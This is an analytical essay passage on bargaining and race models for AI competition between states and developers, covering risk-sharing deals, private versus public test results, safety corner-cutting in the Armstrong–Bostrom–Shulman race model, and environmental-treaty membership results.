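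Two countries that both prefer gambles may have no deal they would both accept. If utility is the square of the amount received, each needs 7,071 of the 10,000 units at even odds, which is more than half. A deal can exist if only one of them likes risk. A United States with these preferences would leave 2,929 units for a China with logarithmic utility, which needs only 100. Fearon thought that few leaders prefer gambles when they risk losing a war, since most want to keep their territory and power. He compared a leader who does to a compulsive gambler and suggested Hitler as a possible example.

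How badly the loser fares matters as much as the rivals' attitude to risk. Suppose the loser kept 1,000 units instead of 1, perhaps because its nuclear weapons still deterred the winner. With logarithmic utility, the favourite would then refuse an even split of the 11,000 units once its chance of winning passed 74%. News can therefore rule out an even split more easily when defeat is less severe, although the rivals also have less to insure against.

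A separate model of AI treaties gives some idea of which attitude to risk is realistic. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) considered two powers that agree to restrain AI development and verify compliance with devices built into AI chips. They gave continued cooperation a value of 1, and gave both losing the race and a catastrophe that harms everyone a value of 0. The value of winning then reflects the attitude to risk. If cooperation means an even split, winning is worth about 1.1 in Forethought's model, 1.4 with square-root utility and 2 if every unit counts equally. Aarne and Petrie considered a value of up to 1.5 reasonable. This figure is a judgement, offered as a compromise between states that want as much territory and as many resources as possible and states that mostly want to keep what they have. A value of 1.5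 would put states closer to the square-root row than to the logarithmic one.

Their model also accounts for the danger of racing. The value of racing is the value of winning multiplied by the chance of winning and the chance of avoiding catastrophe. If winning is worth 1.5 and the risk of catastrophe is 10%, a power prefers an equal treaty when its chance of winning is below 74%. Aarne and Petrie based the 10% partly on a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine-learning researchers, whose median answer was at least a 5% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction.

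They concluded that even a power with an 80% chance of winning might join the treaty. At their illustrative values it would not, because racing is worth 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.8, or 1.08, slightly more than the treaty. It would join if the risk of catastrophe were 20%, or if the weaker side made concessions worth another 8% to it. Adding a 10% risk of catastrophe to Forethought's model has a larger effect. Even a country otherwise sure to win would then get a utility of at most 3.6 from racing, compared with 3.70 from an even split, so the leader would accept equal terms whatever the news about its lead. For very cautious states, evidence that the race is dangerous could keep a deal acceptable despite evidence about who is winning.

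### The argument for signing early

Forethought argues that if the countries always divide the surplus in the same proportions, the country that is behind does better by signing a deal now than by waiting in the hope that its odds improve. The leader, under the same rule, has a reason to wait. The weaker side can then offer the leader a larger share in return for signing early, and both will be better off than if they had waited.

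We can check this claim with the test that moves the American odds from 80% to either 95% or 50%. The table assumes that the countries divide the surplus equally whenever they sign.

| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Sign before the test | 5,789 | 4,211 |
| Sign after it, if American odds rise to 95% | 8,154 | 1,846 |
| Sign after it, if American odds fall to 50% | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Average from waiting | 7,103 | 2,897 |
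| Sure amount worth as much as waiting | 6,927 | 2,573 |

The United States would reject 5,789 units before the test, because waiting is worth 6,927 to it. China would accept anything above 2,573. If China offers the United States 7,100 units and keeps 2,900, both gain by signing before the test, so Forethought's claim holds. But to get the early signature, China gives up about 1,300 units more than the 5,789 that the United States would have received from an equal division of the surplus.

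Forethought says that this concession comes out of the surplus that delay would destroy. In the example, the average surplus falls by 2,683 units if the countries wait, but the gain from signing early is only 499 units, the difference between 10,000 and the sum of the two sure amounts in the last row. The rest of the fall reflects the leader's stronger bargaining position, which would be a loss only for China. Signing early therefore always brings some gain, but it may be much smaller than the surplus figures suggest.

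The gain can be explained without the surplus. The countries could sign today for the probability-weighted average of the terms they would reach after each possible result. Each would receive the same amount on average but without the risk, which a risk-averse country prefers. The argument holds at any starting odds if both countries agree on the probabilities, are risk-averse and trust the deal.

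*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* extends the argument to politics within one country. Almost everyone in the United States might agree today that no small group should be able to take complete control of the government. As it becomes clearer who could gain such power through AI, those people will have more reason to resist limits on it.

Signing early carries risks that the model leaves out. Forethought's main worry is that people would make enormous, lasting commitments before they understood what they were giving up. It cites the vouchers for shares of national wealth that Russia gave its citizens in the 1990s. Most people had never owned shares and were struggling with very high inflation, so they quickly sold their vouchers for very little, and a few insiders became extremely rich. For deals between individuals, Forethought suggests capping what anyone can commit, for instance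 at 10% of their future resources, and letting an agreed authority cancel deals that were plainly unwise when signed. Waiting to learn what the resources are worth may prevent such mistakes, but news about who will win could arrive in the meantime.

### When the rivals disagree about the odds

The model assumes that both countries share one estimate of *p*, but real governments may disagree. According to Fearon, before the Russo-Japanese War began in 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they could defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff gave his side an even chance of winning. Fearon traced much of this disagreement to information about its own forces that Japan could not reveal.

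In Forethought's model, a public test can make a deal possible between two overconfident rivals. If the United States and China each believed that they had a 95% chance of winning, each would demand 6,310 units, for a total of 12,620 when only 10,000 are available. Suppose a public test then favours the United States, and both countries know that the test is right 95% of the time. China's estimate of its own chances drops from 95% to 50%, so it would now accept 100 units. The United States becomes more than 99% confident and demands 9,749. That leaves a surplus of about 151 units, though the terms are very bad for China.

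When the two sides disagree less extremely, a deal is possible from the start, but the argument for signing early can fail. In *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games*, Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019) proved roughly that when two people start with different beliefs, each expects better evidence to bring the other closer to their own view. Each side in a race may therefore welcome a test, expecting it to make its rival more reasonable.

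Suppose each country gives itself an 85% chance of winning. Each would accept 2,512 units instead of racing, which leaves nearly half of the 10,000 units as surplus. Now suppose both expect a test with 95% accuracy, after which they would divide any surplus equally. A country would get about 9,590 units if the test favours it and 410 if it favours the other side, and each thinks the test will probably favour it. Each therefore values waiting at about 5,353 units. No division of 10,000 gives them both that much, so they wait, and one of them ends up with 410. Expected news can therefore prevent a deal between overconfident rivals, even when both would prefer the deal to racing.

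The result that a sender with a concave payoff should produce no evidence also assumes shared beliefs. In *Bayesian persuasion with heterogeneous priors*, Alonso and Câmara give the example of a politician who wants a bureaucrat to work harder. If the two start with the same beliefs and effort is a concave function of what the bureaucrat believes, no experiment can raise effort on average. Alonso and Câmara then examine what changes when the initial beliefs differ.

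Leaders may also fail to update their beliefs the way the model assumes. Fearon pointed out that if rational leaders learned about relative strength during a crisis, a rival's refusal to back down should sometimes lead them to lower their own estimated chance of winning a war. He knew of no clear case in which leaders had reasoned this way, although they often changed their minds about how willing a rival was to fight. If governments discount unwelcome evidence about their own strength, a published evaluation will move *p* less than its accuracy implies. This will reduce both the damage to a sharing deal and any benefit from correcting overconfidence.

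### Whether the winner would keep the deal

An unreliable deal can still be worth signing. Suppose two countries are equally likely to win, and each intends to honour an even split but doubts that the other would. On Forethought's utilities, each should sign even if it thinks there is a 90% chance that the other would keep everything after winning. Without a deal, the loser gets 1 unit for certain, so even a small chance that the winner will share has some value.

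News reduces the favourite's tolerance for the risk of cheating. With a 90% chance of winning, the United States only slightly prefers an even split to racing, so it would sign only if it put the chance that a victorious China would cheat below about 27%. China, with a 10% chance of winning, would sign even if it was almost sure that the United States would cheat. A test that leaves an even split acceptable in the basic model could therefore still end the negotiation, because the favourite now needs much more confidence in enforcement.

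The enforcement methods that Forethought considers also have weaknesses. In one, the two powers grow in step and retaliate against small violations. Fearon's example of two gunslingers shows when this fails. Each would rather live in peace than fight, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. The threat of retaliation cannot deter a shot that kills, because the victim cannot shoot back, however long the two expected to deal with each other. Growing in step could therefore work only if no single violation were decisive, and Forethought acknowledges that a country might secretly develop the technology for a decisive one.

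The powers could also make a shorter commitment, dividing only the resources likely to be useful in the next 20 years and negotiating again later, much as the Antarctic Treaty of 1959 provided for a review after 30 years. This reduces the danger of locking in a mistake. But if one side has pulled ahead by the time they renegotiate, the new terms will reflect its lead, and the earlier deal will not have insured the other side against falling behind. Expecting this, both might race to get ahead before the new talks.

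A power that expects to fall behind may attack rather than wait to negotiate. In Fearon's model of preventive war, two states divide a prize every year, and the stronger one cannot commit to being generous later. Suppose the weaker state has an even chance of winning a war now but only a 20% chance from next year. It would lose the equivalent of one year's prize by fighting, and it values each year's prize 10% less than the previous year's. Fighting now is worth four years' prizes to it, while peace would be worth only 1.9 years' prizes, even if its rival gave up the whole of this year's prize. Clear evidence that a rival will soon pull ahead could therefore lead to an attack that a deal trusted by both sides would have prevented.

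When Forethought summarized the plan in its newsletter, one reader objected that powerful parties have often broken deals they made when they were weaker. Commenters on the Effective Altruism Forum, where finm (2026) posted the summary as *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?*, proposed different deals. OscarD suggested that the United States and China build a single superintelligence together and give each country some influence over its decisions. This would avoid conflict between two separate powers and remove the need to enforce a division of resources. OscarD also thought the countries' disagreement about values could help, because if each believes that a fair process of moral reflection would vindicate its own values, both may expect to do well from the joint system. Michael Dickens replied that countries willing to cooperate this closely should first agree not to build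 superintelligence until there was broad agreement on how to do so safely.

Owen Cotton-Barratt accepted that some useful deals may be possible only early on, but doubted that the paper had identified the right ones. He asked why parties shouldn't sign only general principles of exchange now and leave future institutions to apply them fairly, if those institutions could be trusted to cancel foolish deals. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the summary went further, suggesting that some parties might not need a deal in advance. They could work out later what insurance everyone would have wanted, and the lucky could then compensate the unlucky. The commenter conceded that some parties might be unable to do this when it first mattered. Both proposals require the winner to share once the outcome is known, when a self-interested winner has the least reason to do so.

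## When each rival knows its own position better than the others do

In the two-power model, withholding a test keeps both countries equally uncertain. That assumption is doubtful for AI developers, because a company tests a new system before outsiders can use it and knows which of its training methods have failed. If nobody publishes the results, only its rivals remain uncertain about its position. Publication might then make a deal easier. This is the strongest theoretical objection to applying Hirshleifer's argument to AI.

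One-sided knowledge causes adverse selection, where an offer appeals most to the people its proposer least wants to deal with. This is why B had to treat A's consent to an even split as a bad sign in the pooling example. *Opacity liquidity and disclosure requirements* (2021), a paper on financial markets, distinguishes this problem from shared ignorance. An asset is opaque if people generally know little about what it will pay, but it becomes hard to sell when some of them know more than others.

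However, a developer's private information gives it only a limited idea of its odds of winning, which also depend on its rivals' systems. A company that gets excellent internal test scores learns little about its odds if a competitor may have done just as well. The example below still assumes that one side knows the odds exactly.

### One offer to a rival of unknown strength

Suppose A and B compete for the prizes in Forethought's model, 10,000 units for the winner and 1 for the loser. Both have square-root utility, so winning gives a utility of 100 and losing gives 1. A is either strong, with a 95% chance of winning, or weak, with a 5% chance. A knows which, but B thinks the two are equally likely. B can make A one offer of a guaranteed share, which A must accept or refuse.

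If A did not know its own position either, both rivals would put A's chance of winning at 50%. Each would expect a utility of 50.5 from the race and accept anything above 2,550 units, which would leave a surplus of about 4,900 units. An even split would give each a utility of 70.7.

Once A knows its chance of winning, B is better off making no offer than offering an even split. A strong A expects a utility of 95.05 from racing, so it needs about 9,034 units and refuses 5,000. A weak A needs only about 35 units and accepts. B would therefore get its 5,000 units only when it was 95% likely to win the whole prize anyway. When A was strong, B would have to race with a 5% chance of winning. Offering the split would give B an average utility of only 38.3.

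B could instead offer 9,034 units, which A would accept whether strong or weak, leaving B with 966 units and a utility of 31.1. Or B could offer about 35 units, which only a weak A would accept, for an average utility of 52.9. B does best with the low offer, so there is no deal if A is strong.

A strong A cannot solve the problem by announcing its strength, because a weak A would make the same announcement. A reliable public test can solve it, because B would then offer 9,034 units to a strong A and 35 to a weak one. Either deal would have a surplus of about 930 units.

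| Who knows A's chance of winning | B's offer to a strong A | B's offer to a weak A | B's average utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 2,550 | 2,550 | 86.3 |
| Everyone | 9,034 | 35 | 65.4 |
| Only A | 35 (refused) | 35 | 52.9 |
| No deal is possible | None | None | 50.5 |

A's average utility before it learns its chance is 50.5 in every row, because B never offers more than the minimum. B is best off when nobody knows the odds, worse off when everyone does, and worst off when only A does. Publishing the test therefore hurts B if A doesn't yet know the odds, but helps B if A already does. If the two split the surplus equally after a test, a strong A would also gain from the test and might publish it voluntarily.

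The example works only if B can stop after one offer. When A refuses 35 units, B learns that A is strong and would now like to offer 9,034. But a weak A that expected a second offer would refuse the first one too. Governments seldom end a negotiation after one refusal, so B might find it hard to convince A that the low offer is final, and both sides might delay in the hope of better terms.

### How much the private information has to reveal

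Publication helps in this example because A's secret is so informative. Suppose instead that A's chance is either 60% or 40%. A strong A now needs 3,648 units and a weak A needs 1,648. B does best by offering 3,648, which A accepts in either case. B's utility is 79.7, compared with an average of 66.0 from the lower offer. The two sides reach a deal despite A's secret, and both are fully insured.

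A public test would now mainly let B offer a weak A less. B's average utility would rise to 85.5, while A's would fall from 60.4 to 50.5. The test would also bring back some risk, because the terms would depend on its result. Without the test, the two sides are guaranteed a total of 10,000 units. With it, they would value their uncertain shares only as much as guaranteed amounts totaling about 9,870 units. B switches to the low offer, and publication starts to prevent deals from failing, only when a strong A's chance of winning is above about 80% and a weak A's is below about 20%.

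Denderski and Stoltenberg found a similar threshold in a different setting. The households in their model, which can also represent small countries, share their incomes voluntarily, as in Lepetyuk and Stoltenberg's model. Each household is equally likely to have a high or a low income in any period, and a household that stops sharing must live on its own income from then on. Before deciding whether to stay, each household receives a public signal and a private signal about its income in the next period. The accuracy of each signal can range from 50%, which makes it useless, to 100%.

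More accurate private signals make people worse off in this model, however accurate the public signals are. More accurate public signals also make people worse off if the private signals are useless, as Hirshleifer's argument predicts, but better off if the private signals are accurate enough. In the paper's main illustration, the harm and the benefit cancel out when private signals are right 70% of the time.

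This happens because the arrangement must give households that might leave a reason to stay. Private signals are hidden, so the terms must leave every high-income household with enough to satisfy one that has received good private news. Suppose private signals are right 90% of the time. A household with good private news then expects a high income next period with 90% probability. If it also receives a public signal that is right 80% of the time, good public news raises this probability to 97%, while bad public news lowers it to 69%. Bad public news gives the household a much stronger reason to stay insured, so the arrangement can require a larger contribution from it. After good public news, the household needs only slightly better terms to stay.

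If the private signals were useless, the same public signal would raise the chance from 50% to 80% or lower it to 20%. Households with good public news would then demand more extra income than those with bad news were willing to give up, and less would be left for people with low incomes.

Denderski and Stoltenberg also applied the model to 70 countries, using public forecasts of economic growth from the International Monetary Fund (IMF). They concluded that governments' private information was accurate enough for better public data to improve risk sharing. If governments published what they knew, risk sharing would improve ten times as much as it would with better IMF forecasts.

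This is weaker evidence for publication than it may seem, because nobody observed the governments' private forecasts. Denderski and Stoltenberg inferred how accurate the forecasts were by fitting the model to the amount of risk sharing in the data. In the data, countries with public information of middling quality share less risk than countries with poor or good information. In the model, this pattern comes mainly from differences in secrecy. The benefits may also be small. In two sets of calculations with simplified versions of the model, better public signals were worth between 0.04% and 0.16% of consumption.

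The countries in the model also share risk repeatedly, and they stay in the arrangement because they would lose future help if they left. The winner of an AI race with a decisive strategic advantage would not need future help. But in both the model and the example of A and B, who make a single deal, the argument for publication holds only if private information is good enough to disrupt risk sharing. That threshold is therefore more relevant to AI than the size of the benefit.

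### What a choice of contracts reveals

B might do better by letting A choose between two contracts. One could guarantee A 574 units whoever wins, and the other could give A 9,801 units if it wins and 400 if it loses. If A has a 95% chance of winning, the second contract is worth exactly as much to it as racing, so a strong A would be willing to sign it. If A has a 5% chance, it values the two contracts equally, and a slightly larger guarantee would make it choose the first.

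This menu gives B an average utility of 57.7, compared with 52.9 from its best single offer. B would still prefer a public test, which would give it 65.4. But before learning its strength, A would prefer to keep the information private, because its average utility is 59.5 with the menu and would be 50.5 after the test. The two sides had no such conflict with a single offer, when publication helped B without hurting A.

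Denderski and Stoltenberg considered similar contracts, in which households report their private signals. A household that reports good news gets less help if its income later turns out to be low, so a household that expects a low income has no reason to lie. In a two-period version, these contracts allowed some risk sharing where contracts that ignored the reports could allow none. More accurate public signals still helped when private signals were accurate enough.

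A menu of contracts can also reduce insurance. When A's chance is either 60% or 40%, the single offer of 3,648 units insures both sides fully. B could gain slightly by offering a menu instead, but it would have to leave a strong A partly exposed to the outcome so that a weak A would choose the other contract. The combined value of the deal, measured in guaranteed amounts, would fall from 10,000 units to about 9,840, so the two sides together would be better off if B could make only one offer.

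In *Information Revelation and Market Incompleteness*, Marín and Rahi (2000) studied a related trade-off in financial markets. The traders in their model differ in what they know, what they own and how much they dislike risk, and they use prices to learn what others know. Prices reveal all the private information when the set of securities is complete, but usually only part of it when there are fewer securities.

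Adding securities makes prices reveal more, which has two opposite effects. Uninformed traders become less afraid of dealing with people who know more than they do, which reduces adverse selection, but the Hirshleifer effect becomes stronger. If the Hirshleifer effect outweighs the reduction in adverse selection, everyone prefers fewer securities, and people trade more when there are fewer.

In a companion paper, *Speculative securities*, Marín and Rahi (1999) showed that traders may even prefer a contract with irrelevant noise. Suppose two farmers want to insure against changes in the price of their crop, and one of them privately knows how productive his land will be this year. If they trade a contract that depends only on the crop price, the contract's price reveals what he knows.

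Now suppose the contract also pays out according to a lottery, and the informed farmer already knows the result. When he buys or sells, the other farmer can't tell whether he is responding to the lottery or to his harvest, so the informed farmer's productivity stays partly hidden. The lottery makes the contract a worse hedge and gives the uninformed farmer a new reason to fear being exploited. Both can still be better off if the uninformed farmer is not very risk-averse and has a lot at stake.

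These conditions can be hard to meet. In one example, where the uninformed farmer is a tenth as risk-averse as the other, adding a little noise helps both only if the uninformed farmer has more than 27 times as much land. Marín and Rahi also found that an exchange trying to maximize its fees would never offer the noisy contract, even when all the traders wanted it.

AI rivals can learn from each other's offers and refusals, even though they do not trade at market prices. A company that insists on keeping most of the prize if it wins suggests it expects to win. A contract with the same terms for everyone would reveal less, though a very strong rival might refuse it.

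### When everyone knows a little

In the example above, only A has private information, but every AI developer knows something about its own work. A Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond working paper, *The Value of Information with Heterogeneous Agents and Partially Revealing Prices* (Hatchondo, 2005), analysed an economy in which everyone has private information. Each person owns an equal share of a tree that will pay either 1 unit or 0.1 units, and has a safe income of either 1 unit or 0.5. Utility is logarithmic, so people with the higher income mind the same risk less. Normally they would insure people with the lower income by buying shares of the tree from them.

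Nobody knows how likely the tree is to pay well, or whether 20% or 80% of the population is rich. Each person receives private signals about the tree and tries to learn more from the market price. A poor person reasons that many others are probably poor too, and therefore want to sell. If the price is still fairly high, the tree must be a good investment. The poor thus become more optimistic than the rich, and are less willing to sell the risk that they are least able to bear. As people receive more signals, their beliefs move closer together and this problem shrinks.

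For the values Hatchondo chose, both rich and poor do best when nobody has any information about the tree. They do worse when everyone knows exactly how likely it is to pay well, and worse still when each person has only one private signal. B's outcomes in the single-offer example have the same order, but here the order arises in a market with many traders. The differences are roughly half a percent of consumption or less. Hatchondo chose the values to illustrate the effect, not to match real data, and noted that with other values more information could simply do harm.

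Public news has a similar benefit in a simpler version of the model without private signals. On average, the rich start out believing the tree has a 47% chance of paying well, while the poor believe it has a 53% chance. This small difference is enough for a more accurate public signal to make both groups better off, because the disagreement makes the people who most need insurance less interested in buying it. An overconfident AI rival may undervalue a guaranteed share for the same reason.

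People in the main model would all do best if nobody had any information, but none of them would choose to remain ignorant. If everyone else ignored the available information, a single person who used a signal would gain about 6% of consumption. AI developers have a stronger reason to learn, because they need to test their systems to improve them.

Developers that agreed not to publish test results would still know what they had already learned. Their agreement would protect a deal to share risk only if this private information was a poor guide to who would win. This is most likely early in the race, before anyone has built the systems that will decide it. Later, when a developer may know that it is far ahead, keeping its results secret could prevent a deal that publication would still allow.

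## Race and treaty models: what learning the ranking does to safety and membership

Publishing test results can also change how carefully rivals build their systems and how many countries join a treaty. In the standard models of both effects, nobody is risk-averse or buys insurance, but news can still leave everyone worse off because it changes what people do.

### Cutting corners to win

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) modelled several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *x* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *x* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's system works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

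Each team values a disaster at 0, its own success at 1, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures enmity. If *e* is 0, a team doesn't care who succeeds, and if *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Each team's capability is equally likely to be any number between 0 and μ. If μ is large, teams usually differ so much in capability that skimping on safety gains them little. If μ is small, almost any team can win by taking enough risk.

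The table gives the winner's safety level in a race between two teams and the resulting risk of disaster for two sets of values. Δ is the gap between the two teams' capabilities.

| What the teams know | Winner's safety (at most 1) | Risk if *e* = 1 and μ = 2 | Risk if *e* = 0.5 and μ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither team's capability | μ/(2*e*) | 0% | 50% |
| Only their own capability | *x*/(1 + *e*) | 33% | 78% |
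| Both capabilities | Δ/*e* | 42% | 67% |

Teams that don't know anyone's capability, including their own, all choose the same safety level. A team that knows only its own capability chooses a lower safety level if it is weak, because it has little chance of winning otherwise. A strong team expects to win without lowering safety and has more to lose from a disaster.

When both capabilities are public, the leader takes just enough risk to make overtaking unattractive. If enmity is 0.5 and the leader is ahead by 0.2, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4. The other team would have to cut its safety below 0.2 to overtake, and a win at that level is worth at most 0.2. Letting the leader win is worth half of 0.4, also 0.2, so the second team has no reason to overtake. The closer the two teams are in capability, the more risk the leader has to take.

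Armstrong and colleagues called this the "curse of too much information". In the first set of values, each team's average payoff is 0.5 if nobody knows anything, 0.33 if each knows its own capability, and 0.29 if everyone knows both. The teams would therefore prefer to remain ignorant, like the people in Hirshleifer's economy. But they are worse off because the news leads them to take risks that destroy the prize more often, not because they lose insurance, which they never had.

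This also differs from Hirshleifer's point that news can improve production. A team with no rivals would never be worse off for knowing its own capability, since it could ignore the information. In a race, each team uses what it knows to improve its own chances, and its rival bears part of the resulting harm.

Publishing what each team privately knows can reduce the risk, as it does in the second set of values, from 78% to 67%. But as capability becomes more important, keeping the information private becomes safer, because a reckless winner is then possible only if every team is weak, whereas public information leads to one whenever the top two teams are close.

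This difference grows with the number of teams. If enmity is 0.5 and μ is 6, going from two teams to five raises the risk under public information from 8% to 19%, because the top two are more likely to be close. Under private information, the same change lowers the risk from about 2% to 0.5%, because five teams are less likely than two to all be weak.

### How much a small lead matters

The highest score always wins in this model, which leaves no room for luck. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, revised the model so that a state with a lower score can still win. If two states have scores *k*₁ and *k*₂, the first wins with probability

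1 / (1 + e^(−*m*(*k*₁ − *k*₂))),

where e here is the base of natural logarithms, not enmity. The number *m* is the decisiveness of the race. A lead of 0.1 gives the leader a 52% chance of winning if *m* is 1, 65% if *m* is 6, and 99% if *m* is 50.

Emery-Xu and colleagues proved that private information is never safer than no information. Whether public information is safer than private information depends on decisiveness. In their main illustration, where μ is 1.44 and enmity is 0.9, public information becomes the more dangerous of the two at *m* = 6. Solving their equations for those values gives roughly these risks of disaster:

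| Decisiveness (*m*) | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0% | 36% | 31% |
| 6 | 5% | 43% | 44% |
| 10 | 11% | 47% | 52% |
| Highest score always wins | 20% | 49% | 49% |

The risks under public and private information differ by only about five percentage points in either direction, and the difference disappears again when the highest score always wins. With larger values of μ, public information would still be clearly more dangerous in that case. Total ignorance is much safer than either, but it is rarely an option. In 2013, Armstrong and colleagues thought developers were close to it, since they knew their own resources but not how hard AI would be to build. A company that has tested its own systems knows more than that, so the practical choice is between private and public information.

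The averages for public information hide large differences between races. If *m* is 6, the risk depends on the capability gap as follows:

| Capability gap | Leader's chance of winning | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 63% |
| 0.43 | 70% | 50% |
| 0.8 | 80% | 25% |
| 1.2 | 95% | 4% |

When states learn that they are far apart in the race, they act more safely, because the leader can take precautions with little risk to its lead and the other state gains little by giving them up. If they learn that they are close, they take more risks, because a small sacrifice of safety could decide the race. As the race becomes less decisive, close rivals gain less from sacrificing safety, and their safety improves quickly. Under private information, weak states remain fairly reckless because each fears that its rival is stronger. Public information is therefore safer than private information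 in less decisive races.

The race therefore becomes less dangerous as the news removes more insurance. News that one side is the clear favourite shrinks the surplus in the two-power model, but it makes a disaster much less likely in the race model. If the rivals learn that they are level, almost all the gains from a sharing deal remain, but without a signed deal they are in the most dangerous kind of race.

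A sharing deal could reduce this danger, because enmity (*e*) in the model is how much worse it is to lose than to win. Two equally capable states that know they are equal choose a safety level of 2/(*m* × *e*), or full safety if that is above 1. If *m* is 6, they take full precautions once enmity falls to a third, so that the loser gets at least two-thirds as much as the winner. A binding deal that gave 60% to the winner and 40% to the loser would be enough. In a more decisive race, with *m* at 20, the loser would need about 47%. Close rivals therefore have a reason to sign even if they are indifferent to risk, and to sign before publishing results that show how close they are.

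### Evidence from earlier races

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrated the model with several historical cases. In 1957 Soviet premier Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were producing missiles like sausages, and the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The Americans built missiles quickly rather than giving up, and by 1961 they had 40 intercontinental missiles to the Soviet Union's 4. Reliable information about the Soviet arsenal might have prevented the race.

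The launch of the Sputnik satellite in October 1957 had a different effect. President Eisenhower had given the American satellite programme a low priority, but he made it urgent again after the public Soviet success showed that the two countries were close. An American test launch failed that December, and the United States put a satellite in orbit the following January.

In both cases the evidence is mostly about speed. The Americans built more missiles or launched a satellite sooner, but this doesn't show how much safety they gave up. Emery-Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the space race was probably less dangerous than many other technology races. They also chose the cases to illustrate the model, so the cases cannot be used to estimate how often states behave this way.

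The atomic bomb offers better evidence on decisiveness. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from a pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet scientists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the Americans could forecast fairly accurately when they would have a bomb. They spent heavily to get it, and went ahead with the first test even though some scientists still worried that it might ignite the atmosphere. Einstein later said he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known Germany would fail to build one.

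Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that decisiveness is high when a technology is a new version of an existing one, and low when researchers are still searching for an approach that works. The AI race may be fairly decisive if more computing power reliably produces better systems. If winning instead requires an idea nobody has had yet, a published ranking of today's systems is less likely to cause reckless competition.

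In the models of private information, publishing the ranking was better late in a race, when a developer may secretly know that it is far ahead. The race model gives the same result in that case, because publication would lead weak rivals to stop cutting corners. The two kinds of model conflict only when the leaders are close late in the race. Publication would then increase the danger, and it would add little to the chance of a deal, because neither side's private information could be very favourable.

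### Losers who can also cause a disaster

These conclusions assume that only the winner can cause a disaster, but a losing AI developer may also run dangerous tests during the race. Emery-Xu and colleagues therefore let overall safety depend partly on the loser's precautions. Each state then bears a larger share of the burden of its own caution than it receives of the safety benefit, so both take fewer precautions.

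The effect is large even when nobody knows any capabilities. With *m* at 6 and the same values as before, the risk under no information is 5% if only the winner's precautions count and 48% if both sides' precautions count equally. Ignorance therefore protects much less when every competitor's experiments are dangerous.

Knowing that the gap is large may not always make the weaker side more cautious. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a model of when states deploy risky technologies, a laggard with low capability holds back unless it catches up with the leader. But Emery-Xu and colleagues cite a model by Stafford and others in which a larger gap reduces the risk only when enmity is low, and increases it when enmity is high, perhaps because a state that expects to lose everything sees no point in being careful.

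The news in these models also covers only capability. States do not see their rivals' safety choices before making their own, and they cannot agree to be careful on condition that others are. Emery-Xu and colleagues note that information could raise everyone's welfare if such agreements were possible. An evaluation would help with this if it let rivals check each other's precautions, but not if it only ranked their systems.

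### Treaties signed before or after countries know what they will gain

With more than two countries, news can also change who joins an agreement. Economists have studied this mostly for environmental treaties, where a country that stays out still benefits from what the members do. Na and Shin (1998) showed that three countries might all sign such a treaty before they knew which of them would benefit most, but not after. Finus and Pintassilgo (2010), in *International Environmental Agreements under Uncertainty*, extended the result to any number of countries.

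Each country in their model first decides whether to join and then how much to reduce its pollution. Country *i* receives

θᵢ × *Y* − *y*ᵢ²/2,

where *Y* is the total reduction by all countries, *y*ᵢ is the country's own reduction, and θᵢ is its stake, meaning how much it gains from each unit of reduction. A country outside the treaty considers only itself, so it reduces pollution by its own stake. The members maximize their combined payoff, so each reduces pollution by the sum of all the members' stakes.

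A treaty is stable if no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining. Countries that are indifferent join. When a member leaves, the others stay in the treaty but reduce their efforts, because they no longer take that country's stake into account.

Suppose three countries have stakes of 1, 2 and 3. If all of them sign, each reduces pollution by 6 units, for a total of 18. The table shows what each country receives.

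| Stake | All three sign | Only this country stays out | No treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 10.5 | 5.5 |
| 2 | 18 | 18 | 10 |
| 3 | 36 | 22.5 | 13.5 |

The full treaty is worth 54 in total, and having no treaty is worth 29. But once the countries know their stakes, the first one leaves, since it would get 10.5 outside the treaty and nothing inside it. The second then leaves because it would get 9.5 in a treaty with only the third country and 10 without one. No other pair is stable either, so the countries end up with no treaty and a total of 29.

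If the three countries must decide before learning their stakes, each expects a stake of 2. When the other two sign, a country gets 18 on average whether it signs or not. Since indifferent countries join, all three sign, for a total of 54. The treaty would fail if staying out were even slightly more attractive. With more than three countries, a treaty signed before the stakes are known has three members, and the same tie occurs. The whole advantage of signing early with three members therefore depends on the assumption that indifferent countries join.

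The countries in this model are risk-neutral, so insurance plays no part in these results. Adding a little risk aversion would break the tie in favour of leaving, because joining an early treaty without side payments is riskier than staying out. A member might receive 0, 18 or 36, while a country that stayed out would receive 8, 18 or 28. The early treaty could remove this risk with side payments that guaranteed each member 18 whatever its stake. Risk-averse countries would then strictly prefer to sign. These guarantees are insurance in Hirshleifer's sense, and the countries could no longer agree on them once they knew their stakes.

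If four countries with stakes from 1 to 4 decide whether to join a treaty before learning their stakes, three join and the total averages 162.5. If they decide after learning their stakes, only the two with the largest stakes join, and the total is 118.5. Both totals are below the 200 that all four could achieve together. Most of the difference between early and late signing comes from the late treaty having one fewer member.

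Countries could also decide on membership before learning their stakes and set their pollution targets afterward, which Finus and Pintassilgo call partial learning. This again produces a treaty with three members, and with four countries the average total is 160, almost as much as when they also set the targets before learning their stakes. This arrangement would suit a treaty on AI, since nobody can yet say exactly what it should require. But it assumes that countries cannot leave after learning their stakes. In the three-country example, the first country would want to leave once it learned that membership was worth nothing to it.

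### When side payments reverse the result

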